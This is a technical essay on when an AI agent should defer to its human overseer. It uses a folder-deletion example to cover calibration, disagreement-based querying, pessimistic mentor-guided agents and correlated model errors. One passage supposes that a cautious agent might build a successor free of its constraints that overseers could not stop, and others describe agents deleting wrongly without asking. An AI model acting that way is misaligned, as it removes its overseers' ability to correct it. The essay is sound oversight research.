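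### Calibrated probabilities that hide the right question

Suppose the agent states a probability of 0.99 that the overseer wants each of ten folders deleted. The true probability is 1 for nine of them and 0.9 for the tenth, which averages 0.99, so the agent is calibrated. It deletes all ten and earns $9 \times 10 - 1 = 89$. An agent that could pick out the tenth folder would delete the other nine, ask about that one and earn 97. The first agent can't improve its result by asking more, since asking about all ten would earn only 79.

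The first agent lacks resolution, which is the ability to separate cases with different frequencies. The difference between calibration and resolution goes back to work on weather forecasts and is set out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026). The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. With $\bar f$ for the overall frequency, it splits into three parts:

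$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\overline{(s - f(s))^2}}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\overline{(f(s) - \bar f)^2}}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar f(1 - \bar f)}_{\text{difficulty}}.$$

A lower Brier score is better. In the example, miscalibration is zero for both agents and difficulty is 0.0099. The first agent has a resolution of 0 and the second has 0.0009, so their scores are 0.0099 and 0.0090. That gap of 0.0009 corresponds to a difference of 8 in payoff, because a wrong deletion loses so much more than a question does. A designer comparing the two agents by their Brier scores could easily overlook such a small gap.

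Poor resolution can also make an agent ask too many questions. On the drive with three groups of folders, at 0.1, 0.9 and 0.99, an agent that stated the overall frequency of 0.518 for every folder would ask about all 1,000 and earn 3,180 instead of 3,880. According to *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), some standard methods for correcting a language model's confidence do nearly the same thing by pulling the probabilities towards the overall frequency. The resulting probabilities have a low calibration error but are little help with decisions.

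### Does confidence predict error?

Pathak and Krishna's robot study tested whether six open vision-language models could diagnose each failure from eight camera images, with 35 or 36 test cases for each of two types of failure. None reliably did better than always naming the most common cause, and the confidence they reported did not indicate this. When an object slipped from the gripper, Qwen2.5-VL always reported 50% confidence and Cosmos-Reason2 always reported 100%, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined.

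The camera images contained little evidence about slipping objects, but the robot's force sensors did. When the researchers supplied the sensor readings as text, four models' diagnoses were right about half the time. The models' stated confidence still didn't predict which diagnoses were right, and two models tended to state higher confidence when they were wrong. The only useful signal was the probability that one model, Pixtral, assigned internally to its answer. Using that probability to decide when to ask a human captured 56% of the possible gain from asking only when Pixtral was wrong.

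The researchers also varied the cost of a question from 1 to 10. Given how often the models were right about slipping objects, they should have asked when the cost was below about 5.3 and otherwise acted on their own diagnosis. Three models always asked, whatever the cost. A fourth, InternVL3, asked in 97% of cases at the lowest cost and 77% at the highest. Llama asked in only 19–29% of cases, so it lost most when the cost was low.

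Cosmos-Reason2 responded to the wording of the prompt instead of the cost. It asked in 89% of cases when the prompt stated the costs, but in 11% when the prompt gave the rule itself, which is to ask whenever the chance of being right is below the correct threshold. The model applied the rule but put its chance of being right at 100%, so it seldom asked.

These were small models, and the tests measured uncertainty about the cause of a failure, not about what someone wanted. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) is closer to the overseer's case. It separates an agent's confidence in its next action from its uncertainty about the request. A single confidence score combines the two. An agent may be unsure because many products look alike or because "find me a shirt" doesn't give a size, and only the user can supply the size.

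Matsnev tested the method on online shopping and simulated household tasks, after removing details from half of the requests. At each step, the agent rated from 0 to 1 how incomplete the request was, and it had to ask for clarification if the rating reached 0.5. Five language models each attempted 100 tasks of each kind. An agent's F1 score is high only if it asks about most of the incomplete requests and few of the complete ones. On household tasks, the method's average F1 score was 0.68, compared with 0.39 for agents that reported a single confidence score and 0.50 for agents that also kept a record of their earlier scores. On shopping tasks, it was 0.46, compared with 0.18 and 0.21.

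The same rating meant different things from different models. On household tasks, GPT-5.1 had an F1 score of 0.74 at a threshold of 0.25 but only 0.07 at 0.75, because it seldom gave ratings that high. DeepSeek-v3.2 did best at 0.75. On shopping tasks, GPT-5.1 noticed only about one in ten incomplete requests at the standard threshold. Asking for the extra rating may also have distracted the models slightly, since their average success rate across all the tests was 28.6% with a single score and 27.0% with the extra rating.

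GPT-5.1's confidence in its actions was too high in every test, with an average gap of 0.24 to 0.66 between its confidence and its success rate. Matsnev concludes that such scores are useful for ranking cases but not as probabilities. How well they ranked cases also depended on the task. With the simplest method, GPT-5.1's final confidence was higher for a success than for a failure about 85% of the time on household tasks, but only 42% of the time on a set of realistic websites, which is worse than chance.

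Some apparent skill at ranking attempts by their chance of success comes from differences in their length. One common method multiplies the confidence scores from all the steps. When Matsnev replaced those scores with random numbers, the products predicted success on household tasks about as well as before, because failed attempts took more steps.

### Confidence late in a task

Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step of a task how likely they were to succeed in the end. The table shows how far these forecasts were above or below the actual success rate, early and late in the task.

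| Model | Task | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Answering questions by searching | 0.66 | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Answering questions by searching | 0.72 | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Household tasks | 0.51 | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Household tasks | 0.32 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four models were far too confident by the end of the task, though Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 forecasts. An average over the whole task partly hides this overconfidence. Qwen2.5-32B was underconfident early and overconfident late, and its calibration error across all steps was a modest 0.125. Gemini was more accurate than Qwen2.5-32B on the same questions but less well calibrated, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily need less checking. All these models are older than the current leading ones.

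The household tasks came with a program that detected when a step took the agent further from its goal. The first such error typically happened a third of the way through an attempt for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama. At that step, the two models reported an average confidence of about 85%. More than nine in ten of the attempts with an error failed, often because the agent used up its remaining steps undoing the damage. An agent that waited for its confidence to fall before asking a human would probably have asked too late.

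Giving an agent more information can improve its calibration. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026), agents used specialised scientific software and predicted their own scores. On average, their predictions were too high. The error was much smaller when the instructions included a full procedure for the task. A tool that let the agents check their answers also reduced it, but telling them to verify their work did not. This is a problem for the value rule, because an agent with poor instructions has the most to gain from asking and is also the most likely to overestimate how well it is doing.

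### Recalibrating on the overseer's answers

Designers can correct an agent's probabilities by comparing them with answers it has not learned from. If the agent states 0.99 for 100 folders and the overseer wants to keep ten of them, the designer can replace 0.99 with 0.90 in future, and the agent will then ask about such folders. Collecting those 100 answers loses 100 in total if 0.99 was correct and gains 800 if the true frequency is 0.90. Smaller errors are harder to find. The overseer would want to keep about two folders out of 100 if the true frequency is 0.98 and about one if it is 0.99, and chance could easily produce that difference.

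Most methods fit a simple curve, which takes less data than correcting each probability separately. Temperature scaling converts each probability to the logarithm of its odds, divides by a constant $T$ and converts back. A $T$ of 2.1 turns 0.95 into about 0.80, 0.99 into 0.90 and 0.999 into 0.96. Platt scaling also adds a constant.

These corrections never change the order of the cases, so they can't improve resolution. If every folder gets a forecast of 0.99, adjusting that number won't identify the one in ten that is doubtful. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, 25 labelled runs were enough to improve calibration about three quarters of the time, but even 200 didn't improve the ranking. Llama's forecasts on household tasks were higher for failures than for successes. Recalibration brought its calibration error below 0.001 because it replaced nearly all the forecasts with the same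 number.

A correction may also stop working when the agent moves to a new setting. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested this with 13 language models that judged whether answers were correct. Across 1,176 combinations of models and tasks, the researchers fitted corrections on one kind of task, such as mathematics, and applied them to another, such as summarizing. Platt scaling fitted on the old task had a harm rate of 34%, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted on just 16 labelled examples from the new task.

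Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration in a new setting without labelled examples from it or an assumption about what has stayed the same. Suppose an agent moves from an engineering team's drive to a legal department's. The folders may have the same kinds of names and dates, so the agent gives them the same probabilities, but the lawyers may have to keep old files that the engineers would have deleted. The agent can't learn this by looking at the folders, so the department has to tell it.

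*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) found a similar failure in a small classifier trained to decide when a model had watched enough of a video to answer a question about it. The classifier's calibration error was 0.10–0.14 on familiar material and 0.81 on an outside test. On that test, it made the right decision 14% of the time with its old threshold and 87% of the time with a threshold chosen using the new data. But when the share of positive cases had stayed the same, resetting the threshold with newly labelled data made the classifier slightly less accurate.

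The choice of correction method also matters. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested two versions of a correction based on how often a model's answers agree. One version kept its advantage when the language or subject changed, but the other did worse than the model's uncorrected probabilities on new kinds of mathematics problems. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), temperature scaling only partly corrected a model's overconfidence on unfamiliar data, and errors remained at the highest probabilities, where the agent on the shared drive deletes without asking.

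Pathak and Krishna recommend using the agent's measured accuracy in the rule instead of its confidence. Before putting a robot to work, its operators would stage failures of each type and record how often the robot diagnoses them correctly. They would repeat the measurement whenever the model, the environment or the costs changed. This method can't distinguish between two failures of the same type, but the models in their study could hardly do that anyway.

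On the shared drive, the answers the agent collects in normal use are not enough to measure its calibration. The agent asks only about folders it rates between 0.2 and 0.98, so it never learns what the overseer thinks of the folders at 0.99, which it deletes without asking. To check whether its 0.99 predictions are right 99% of the time, the overseer has to review some of those folders before the agent deletes them.

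## Asking when plausible models of the overseer disagree

A disagreement trigger can lead an agent to ask about some folders it would otherwise delete without asking. The agent keeps several models of the overseer that all fit the overseer's answers so far, and it asks when these models predict different answers about the current folder.

Suppose the agent puts $p$ at 0.5 for some folder. It might be confident that the overseer deletes half of all such folders, in no pattern that the agent can see. Or it might give equal weight to two models, one in which the overseer deletes all such folders and one in which the overseer keeps them all. The averaged probability is 0.5 in both cases, but the models disagree only in the second.

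Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the answers, and epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster, who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% but be unsure of that estimate because there is little data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that researchers use these two terms for too many different quantities, and that how much uncertainty an agent can remove depends on what data it will collect. For example, an overseer who seems to keep folders at random may become predictable once the agent asks why.

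### From committees to mutual information

The idea of asking where models disagree goes back to *Query by Committee* by Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992). They trained several "students" on the same answers from a "teacher", then chose the question on which the students split evenly.

Suppose the overseer deletes every folder older than some cut-off, and the agent knows from earlier answers only that the cut-off is between one and three years. Each committee member is a cut-off drawn at random from that range. A five-year-old folder is older than all of these cut-offs, but a two-year-old folder is older than only about half of them, so the agent asks about the two-year-old one. With a large committee, each answer halves the range, and ten answers narrow it from two years to less than a day. If the agent asked about random folders instead, more and more of its questions would fall outside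 the remaining range and provide no new information. In a game of this kind, Seung and colleagues found that the error falls exponentially with the number of questions when the agent uses a committee, but only in inverse proportion to that number when it doesn't. *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) proved that two members are enough for an exponential fall, provided the information gained from each question stays above some fixed amount.

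The 1992 committee assumed that the teacher follows a fixed rule without exceptions. Real overseers make exceptions, so a good measure of disagreement has to ignore the variation that every model expects. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model. If model $\theta$ gives "delete it" a probability of $p_\theta$, and $\bar p$ is the average over models, weighted by the agent's belief in each, this is

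$$I = H(\bar p) - \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, H(p_\theta).$$

If both models give 0.5, $I$ is $1 - 1 = 0$. If one gives 1 and the other gives 0, $I$ is $1 - 0 = 1$ bit. The information gain in the earlier table measured what an answer reveals about the folder, whereas $I$ measures what it reveals about which model of the overseer is right. Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations in which learners that relied on plain entropy kept asking about cases with noisy answers. Their formula is also quick to compute, because the agent needs only its models' current predictions and doesn't have to update its beliefs for every possible reply.

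Mutual information can still lead an agent to ask about irrelevant differences between models. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that the measure ignores which cases the learner will have to predict. For example, two models of the overseer might disagree sharply about video files on a drive that will never contain any. The paper also notes that the agent uses its own forecasts of future answers to estimate how much it will learn in the long run, so the estimate can be far off when it has little data.

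Because a single neural network provides no alternative models, designers often train several on different samples of the same data and treat the spread of their outputs as disagreement. *EnsembleDAgger* (2018) calls this spread the learner's doubt and lets the learner act only if its doubt is below a threshold and its action is close to the expert's.

### An imitator that asks with the leftover probability

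Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, turned disagreement into an exact probability of asking. Their agent tries to act as the overseer would have acted. At each step it does the following:

1. It weights its models of the overseer by Bayesian updating, using only the actions that the overseer chose.
2. It ranks the models by weight, and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
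3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. The agent asks with the probability left over, and the overseer then chooses the action.

Suppose one model assigns probability 0.9 to the overseer deleting a folder and 0.1 to keeping it, while another assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The lowest probabilities are 0.6 for deleting and 0.1 for keeping, which leaves 0.3 for asking. With only two actions, the probability of asking is the gap between the highest and lowest predictions for either action.

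A model's weight affects only whether the agent keeps it. Suppose the two models have weights of 0.7 and 0.25, and a third, with weight 0.05, gives deletion a probability of 0.2. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the agent drops the third model. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, the agent keeps it, so the lowest probabilities become 0.2 and 0.1 and the agent asks 70% of the time. The averaged probability of deletion is 0.79 in both cases.

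As long as the true model is among those kept, the agent is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the overseer would be. Let $\theta_t$ be the probability of asking at step $t$. Including the cases where the agent asks and the overseer chooses, the total probability of any action is at most $1 + \theta_t$ times what it would be if the overseer always acted. An action the overseer would never take therefore has probability zero.

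The paper includes a small simulation of a travel agency that recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each client wants four features, such as vegetarian options or a Michelin star, with probabilities of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 531,441 possible models of the employee whom the agent imitates. A client quits if the recommendations become clearly inconsistent with those probabilities. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the agent asked an average of 487 times, for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit.

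### What the imitator's theorems guarantee

Most earlier theory of imitation applied to agents that can start again after a failure, like a driver who gets a new car after each crash. Cohen and colleagues allow for a single run with no restarts. They assume that the true model is on the agent's list, with some initial weight $w$. If $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3\Big] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w} + 12\Big).$$

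Because the sum is finite over an endless run, the probability of asking must shrink towards zero. The total number of questions may still be unlimited. For example, a probability of $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ satisfies the theorem, but the expected number of questions grows without limit.

With probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, the true model stays in the set of kept models throughout the run. As long as it does, another theorem bounds the probability of any bad event over a given number of steps. The bound depends on how likely the event would have been if the overseer had acted throughout, and it goes to zero as that probability does.

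These guarantees are numerically very weak. With two actions, $w = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.0001$, the true model stays under consideration with probability at least 99%, but the limit on the sum of $\theta_t^3$ is about $5 \times 10^{15}$. Even for a single step, the limit on bad events falls below 1 only if the overseer's own chance of causing them is less than $10^{-50{,}000}$. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds depend heavily on $w$, and suggest reducing the problem by letting the overseer make all the choices for an initial period. The travel agency simulation suggests that the agent asks far less in practice than the theorem allows, though the agent there had a short list of models that included the right one.

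The theorem on bad events also assumes that an action has the same effects whoever chooses it, which can easily fail on the shared drive. Suppose the overseer deletes half the folders of a certain kind because they know which ones are unwanted, and the agent can't tell the two halves apart. Once the agent has seen enough choices, all its plausible models give a 0.5 probability that the overseer would delete any such folder. The agent then stops asking and deletes half of them at random, for an average payoff of −22.5 per folder. Under the value-of-information rule, it would ask about each folder, for a payoff of 3 per folder.

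### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) applies similar caution to an agent that seeks reward instead of imitating someone. The agent has models of the world, including which actions bring reward, and can hand any decision to a mentor.

The agent selects world-models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, such as 95%. It rates each plan by the lowest expected reward the plan gets in any of these models, and picks the plan with the highest rating. To decide whether to ask, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. It asks the mentor when this reward exceeds the rating of its best plan by more than a random positive margin, or when that rating is zero, the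 lowest possible reward.

The theory uses rewards between 0 and 1, so here a wrong deletion earns 0, leaving the folder earns 0.91, and a correct deletion earns 1. At $p = 0.96$, an agent with $\beta = 0.95$ considers only the world where the overseer wants the folder gone, so it prefers to delete it. An agent with $\beta = 0.97$ considers both worlds, so it rates deletion at 0 and prefers to leave the folder. A mentor could improve on this by at most 0.09. If the random margin is equally likely to be anything up to 2, the agent asks at most about 4% of the time. The value rule would always ask here, because the answer is worth 4. Pessimism keeps this agent from deleting the wrong folder, but it often makes the agent leave a useless one in place.

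Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking goes to zero and that the agent's expected reward approaches or exceeds the mentor's. Both results require the true world and the mentor's true policy to be on the agent's lists, and neither gives a rate of convergence. The reward result also compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has already deleted the wrong folders is compared with a mentor who takes over after the deletion. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* groups this result with guarantees that measure performance relative to earlier errors.

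Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Suppose nobody has ever erased the drive's backups. One of the agent's world-models matches the real world exactly until someone erases them, and predicts zero reward forever after that. No evidence so far can count against this model, so its weight stays at a fixed fraction $c$ of the true model's weight. If $\beta$ is high enough to include it, any plan that begins by erasing the backups has a rating of zero, and the agent either does something else or asks. With $w$ now the initial weight of the true world-model, the probability that the agent is never the first to cause the event is at least

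$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}.$$

The designers don't have to list such events in advance, as long as a program could recognize them within the computing limits the designers set for the agent's models. But the required pessimism can be extreme. If $w$ is 0.01 and $c$ is 0.001, a 99% guarantee needs $\beta = 0.9999999$. The theorem also covers only the first occurrence of an event, so it no longer applies once a mentor has erased the backups, even by accident.

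Even a very pessimistic agent can do more than imitate its mentor. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, however high its pessimism $\beta$ is.

### Disagreement compared with the value of information

The value-of-information rule uses a single averaged belief, which can hide a model that the agent should take seriously. Suppose the agent has just moved to the legal department's drive. It gives a weight of 0.995 to a model in which the lawyers want each old folder deleted with probability 0.995, and a weight of 0.005 to a model in which they must keep every folder. The average probability is 0.99, so the value rule, applied one folder at a time, deletes the folders without asking. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the imitator keeps both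 models and asks about the first folder with probability 0.995. If the first model is right, the imitator usually asks only one question, because the answer "delete it" rules out the second model. If the first model is wrong, asking prevents a series of losses of 100. The weight of 0.005 might be much too low, but the imitator behaves the same way as long as the weight is above the threshold.

Asking when plausible models disagree protects the agent from weighting its models wrongly, but not from a mistake that all the models share. It also doesn't take the payoffs into account. The table compares the triggers in several cases, assuming that the agent keeps all the models, weights them equally and gets correct answers.

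| What the models predict | Mutual information (bits) | Probability that the imitator asks | Value of the answer minus query cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete: 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Delete: 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Delete: 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| Delete: 1 and 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −1.0 |
| Eight models, each certain of a different naming scheme | 3 | 1 | −2.0 |

The imitator always asks about the naming schemes, even though the overseer would hardly care which one it used. It never asks when both models give 0.5, although asking would settle whether to delete the folder. The value column counts only the folder in question, so it understates the value of answers that also apply to similar folders.

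The pessimistic agent does take payoffs into account, since it compares rewards in each world. If every naming scheme earns the same reward, no mentor can do better than the agent, so the agent has no reason to ask.

### Combining disagreement with the stakes

A simple way to combine the two is to calculate the value of asking separately under each plausible model. Suppose the agent gives 0.95 weight to a model that outputs 0.999 and 0.05 weight to one that outputs 0.9. If it acted on the weighted average, 0.994, it would delete the folder. Asking instead of deleting is worth only 0.1 under the first model, but 10 under the second. An agent that asks whenever the value exceeds the query cost under any plausible model would ask here, but still wouldn't ask about naming schemes.

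An agent can also weigh disagreement by its stakes using regret, the amount by which a plan falls short of the best one. Minimax regret picks the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. Wrongly deleting the folder falls short by 100 and wrongly leaving it by 10, so the agent leaves it, knowing that it may be giving up 10. Worst-case reasoning ignores that forgone gain. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) tested both approaches on an agent that knew only a range for each reward, and the plans chosen by minimax regret did much better. The agent asked nothing about most of the 1,000 combinations of situation and action, and up to eight questions about a few that mattered a great deal. It typically found a nearly optimal plan in fewer than 50 questions. However, minimax regret uses no probabilities, so on the shared drive it would treat a one in a million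 chance of a wrong deletion like an even chance unless the designers first removed the implausible models.

In robotics, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) add an estimate of risk in *ThriftyDAgger*, arguing that disagreement among networks doesn't measure how precisely the robot has to move. Placing an object on a crowded shelf may be familiar but easy to get wrong, while taking a different route through empty space does no harm. Their robot calls for help if its networks disagree strongly or if it estimates a low chance of completing the task. The user chooses a target rate of interruptions, and the system sets both thresholds from past data. Ten people tried the method while supervising three simulated robots and doing a separate concentration task. The robots performed 80% better than with the next best method, and the people performed 58% better. Because strong disagreement is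 enough to trigger a call, the robot can still ask about differences that don't matter.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) return to a single averaged belief but change the payoffs. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models also allow for a large loss, $-L$. As the agent keeps receiving good rewards, it assigns this loss a low probability in familiar situations. In a new kind of situation, past experience rules out less, so the models that predict the loss lower the expected reward. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the best expected reward it can find is −1 or lower. If $L$ is 1,000, a 0.2% chance of a reward of −1,000 from then on is enough, since $1 - 1{,}001 \times 0.002 \approx -1$.

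The agent also hands control to a mentor at random moments, less and less often, to learn what its mentors can do. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it falls noticeably short of the best mentor in only about $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps. The 2020 agent had no such rate. If $L$ is large enough, the agent is never the first to cause any event that a short program can recognize. Each extra bit in the program's length doubles the $L$ required, and a larger $L$ makes the agent more conservative.

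The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so the same guarantee stops it from reaching simple goals that its mentors never reach. It might also build a successor without its constraints, and a mentor who took over later might be unable to stop that successor. Nobody can run the agent exactly, because its beliefs cover every computable environment. The researchers have not yet tested whether an approximation with neural networks would stay as cautious.

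## When every model of the overseer is wrong

Suppose a folder contains evidence for a lawsuit, and the company's lawyers have told staff to preserve it. The overseer knows about this legal hold and would refuse to delete the folder. The agent has five models of the overseer, all based on the same past approvals, and none accounts for legal holds. Because the folder looks old and unused, each model assigns a 0.99 probability that the overseer wants it deleted.

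Neither disagreement nor the value-of-information rule leads the agent to ask, because the five predictions are identical and, at 0.99, a correct answer is worth less than the query cost. The agent deletes the folder and loses 100.

An agent's set of models is misspecified when none of them correctly describes the overseer. Disagreement measures only how far the models are from one another, so they can all agree and still be wrong about the overseer. Cohen and Hutter's proofs assume that the set includes the true model, so their guarantees don't apply here.

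### How more answers can produce false agreement

Getting more answers doesn't always help. Suppose hypothesis A gives "delete it" a probability of $p_A$, hypothesis B gives it $p_B$, and the overseer says "delete it" in a share $f$ of cases. With Bayesian updating, the logarithm of the odds of A over B then grows, on average, by this amount per answer:

$$f\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B} + (1-f)\ln\frac{1-p_A}{1-p_B}.$$

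In the long run, nearly all the weight goes to the hypothesis that assigns the highest average log probability to the answers. This is the true hypothesis if it is on the list, and otherwise the false one that scores highest, even if it predicts the answers poorly.

Suppose the overseer wants 95% of a certain kind of folder deleted, and the other 5% are under a legal hold that the agent can't see. The agent considers two hypotheses, that the proportion is 0.99 and that it is 0.80. It weights them equally at first, so its average estimate is 0.895 and it rightly asks. After 57 answers of "delete it" and three of "keep it", the odds favour 0.99 by about 24 to 1. The average is now above 0.98, so the agent stops asking.

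The winning hypothesis also leads to worse decisions than the losing one. An agent that believed 0.80 would ask about every such folder and earn 7.5 on average, while one that believes 0.99 deletes them all and earns 4.5. Updating favours the hypothesis that predicts better, regardless of how much a wrong prediction would lose.

If the agent also had a hypothesis at 0.95, updating would settle on it and the agent would keep asking, but the agent still couldn't tell which folders were under the hold.

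### What disagreement can detect

Whether disagreement reveals an error depends on where the error comes from.

| Source of the error | Example on the shared drive | Does disagreement reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs on which the models differ | The drive gets its first video projects, which some models treat as clutter and others as finished work | Yes |
| Familiar inputs whose right answer has changed | The overseer used to delete old exports, but new rules require keeping them | No, because the models see the same kind of folder as before and make the same predictions |
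| A feature that no model represents | Some exports are under a legal hold, and no model uses the list of holds | No, because the models can't tell these exports from the others |

New answers will eventually correct the models if the overseer now wants to keep all old exports. If the models have no feature for whether an export is under a hold, new answers can only correct their average prediction across exports with and without holds.

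Two studies of robots that predict the effects of their actions show how disagreement between models fails in practice. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) simulated a robot pushing a T-shaped block. Three neural networks predicted features of the robot's next camera image. The researchers ran 200 pairs of identical simulations, changing something partway through one simulation in each pair.

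When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times. An alarm based on disagreement, set to go off in 5% of unchanged runs, went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which did not affect how the block moved, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its usual level, more than any change in friction did.

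The networks received three successive frames, from which they could have inferred how the block was moving. But in their training data the floor always had the same friction and the block moved only while the robot pushed it, so the latest frame was nearly enough to predict the next one. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier frames with copies of the latest, the networks' error hardly changed, even on the slippery floor. The original frames did contain usable information, since a separate classifier given the same frames ranked a slippery run above a normal one 77% of the time.

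The study covers a single task, and the three networks had only about 5% of the usual training. However, a fully trained version of the model also ignored the block's motion.

Disagreement can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, where it ought to work best. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested five networks on a simulated running task. When the actions came from a controller trained for the task, and so resembled the training data, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the size of the error. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that disagreement ranked the cases exactly by size of error, and 0 would mean that it didn't help to rank them. When the actions were random, the correlation was 0.027, which is indistinguishable from 0.

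One possible remedy, raising the uncertainty estimate for inputs far from the training data, has had mixed results. Vakalis combined disagreement with a measure of this distance, which slightly improved the ranking for these five networks. The same formula slightly worsened the ranking for two other types of model, where the correlation fell from 0.776 to 0.756 and from 0.417 to 0.388.

Both studies tested predictions of physical scenes, not of overseers. They show that real networks can fail in the ways the table lists, but not how often an agent on a shared drive would do so.

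### Agreement as evidence of accuracy

Agreement between models can be evidence that they are right. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data but with different random starting points or a different order of examples. The share of new images on which the two disagreed was close to the share that each got wrong, so the researchers could estimate the error rate without knowing the right answers. They also proved that the two shares are equal on average if the combined predictions of many such classifiers are calibrated.

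For the folder under the legal hold, this method would estimate an error rate of about zero, because all five models predict "delete it". The estimate is wrong because the models are not calibrated on folders of that kind. Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the argument is circular, because checking calibration on new data requires the right answers, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly.

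They also tested 25 image classifiers on familiar images and on images from a partly different source. On both sets, calibration got worse as they included images on which the classifiers disagreed more. An agent's averaged probability is therefore probably least reliable where its models disagree, which is a reason to ask a human there even if the value of an answer, calculated from that average, is low. However, the error rate rose steadily with disagreement, so disagreement was useful for ranking the images by how likely the classifiers were to get them wrong.

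### Shared errors about people

Predicting how a person will drive is closer to predicting an overseer. In *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021) compared a neural network that predicts drivers' movements with a simpler planner, which assumes that drivers want to make progress, stay in lane and avoid collisions. The network was more accurate on familiar roads and much less accurate elsewhere, so the researchers looked for a way to detect when to switch to the planner. One method was to train five copies of the network on the same data and switch when the copies disagreed.

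The table gives the average error in metres in three unfamiliar settings. In the first column, the training data showed cars leaving a roundabout by only one exit, and the test included the other exits.

| Method | New exits | New maps | Noisy measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network only | 2.96 | 1.69 | 7.09 |
| Planner only | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Switch when five networks disagree | 1.27 | 0.94 | 2.27 |
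| Switch when a classifier flags the prediction | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| Switch after watching the driver for 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.85 | 1.52 |
| Switch after watching the driver for 30 steps | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Disagreement among the five networks was much better than relying on the network alone, but in two of the three settings it did worse than always using the planner. The five networks often made the same wrong prediction. The classifier, which learned from the network's past mistakes, did better because it picked up obvious signs of trouble, such as a predicted path that left the road. A legal hold gives no such sign. Watching the driver for 30 steps worked best, but by then the predicted movement was over.

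Reward models are closer still to models of an overseer. They predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers use their scores to train language models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding*, trained language models on the combined scores of five reward models and found that all five could share a mistake. In the human preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training, about half of the language model's answers were lists. In a separate task, summaries doubled in length.

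Training made these shared mistakes worse, because it pushed the language model towards whatever the reward models scored highly, even when the scores were wrong. An agent that searches a drive for folders it can delete without asking has a similar problem. It picks the folders with the highest $p$, and some of these have a high $p$ only because every model makes the same mistake about them.

Making up the group from different language models may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

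*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If every model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ forecasts has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\Big).$$

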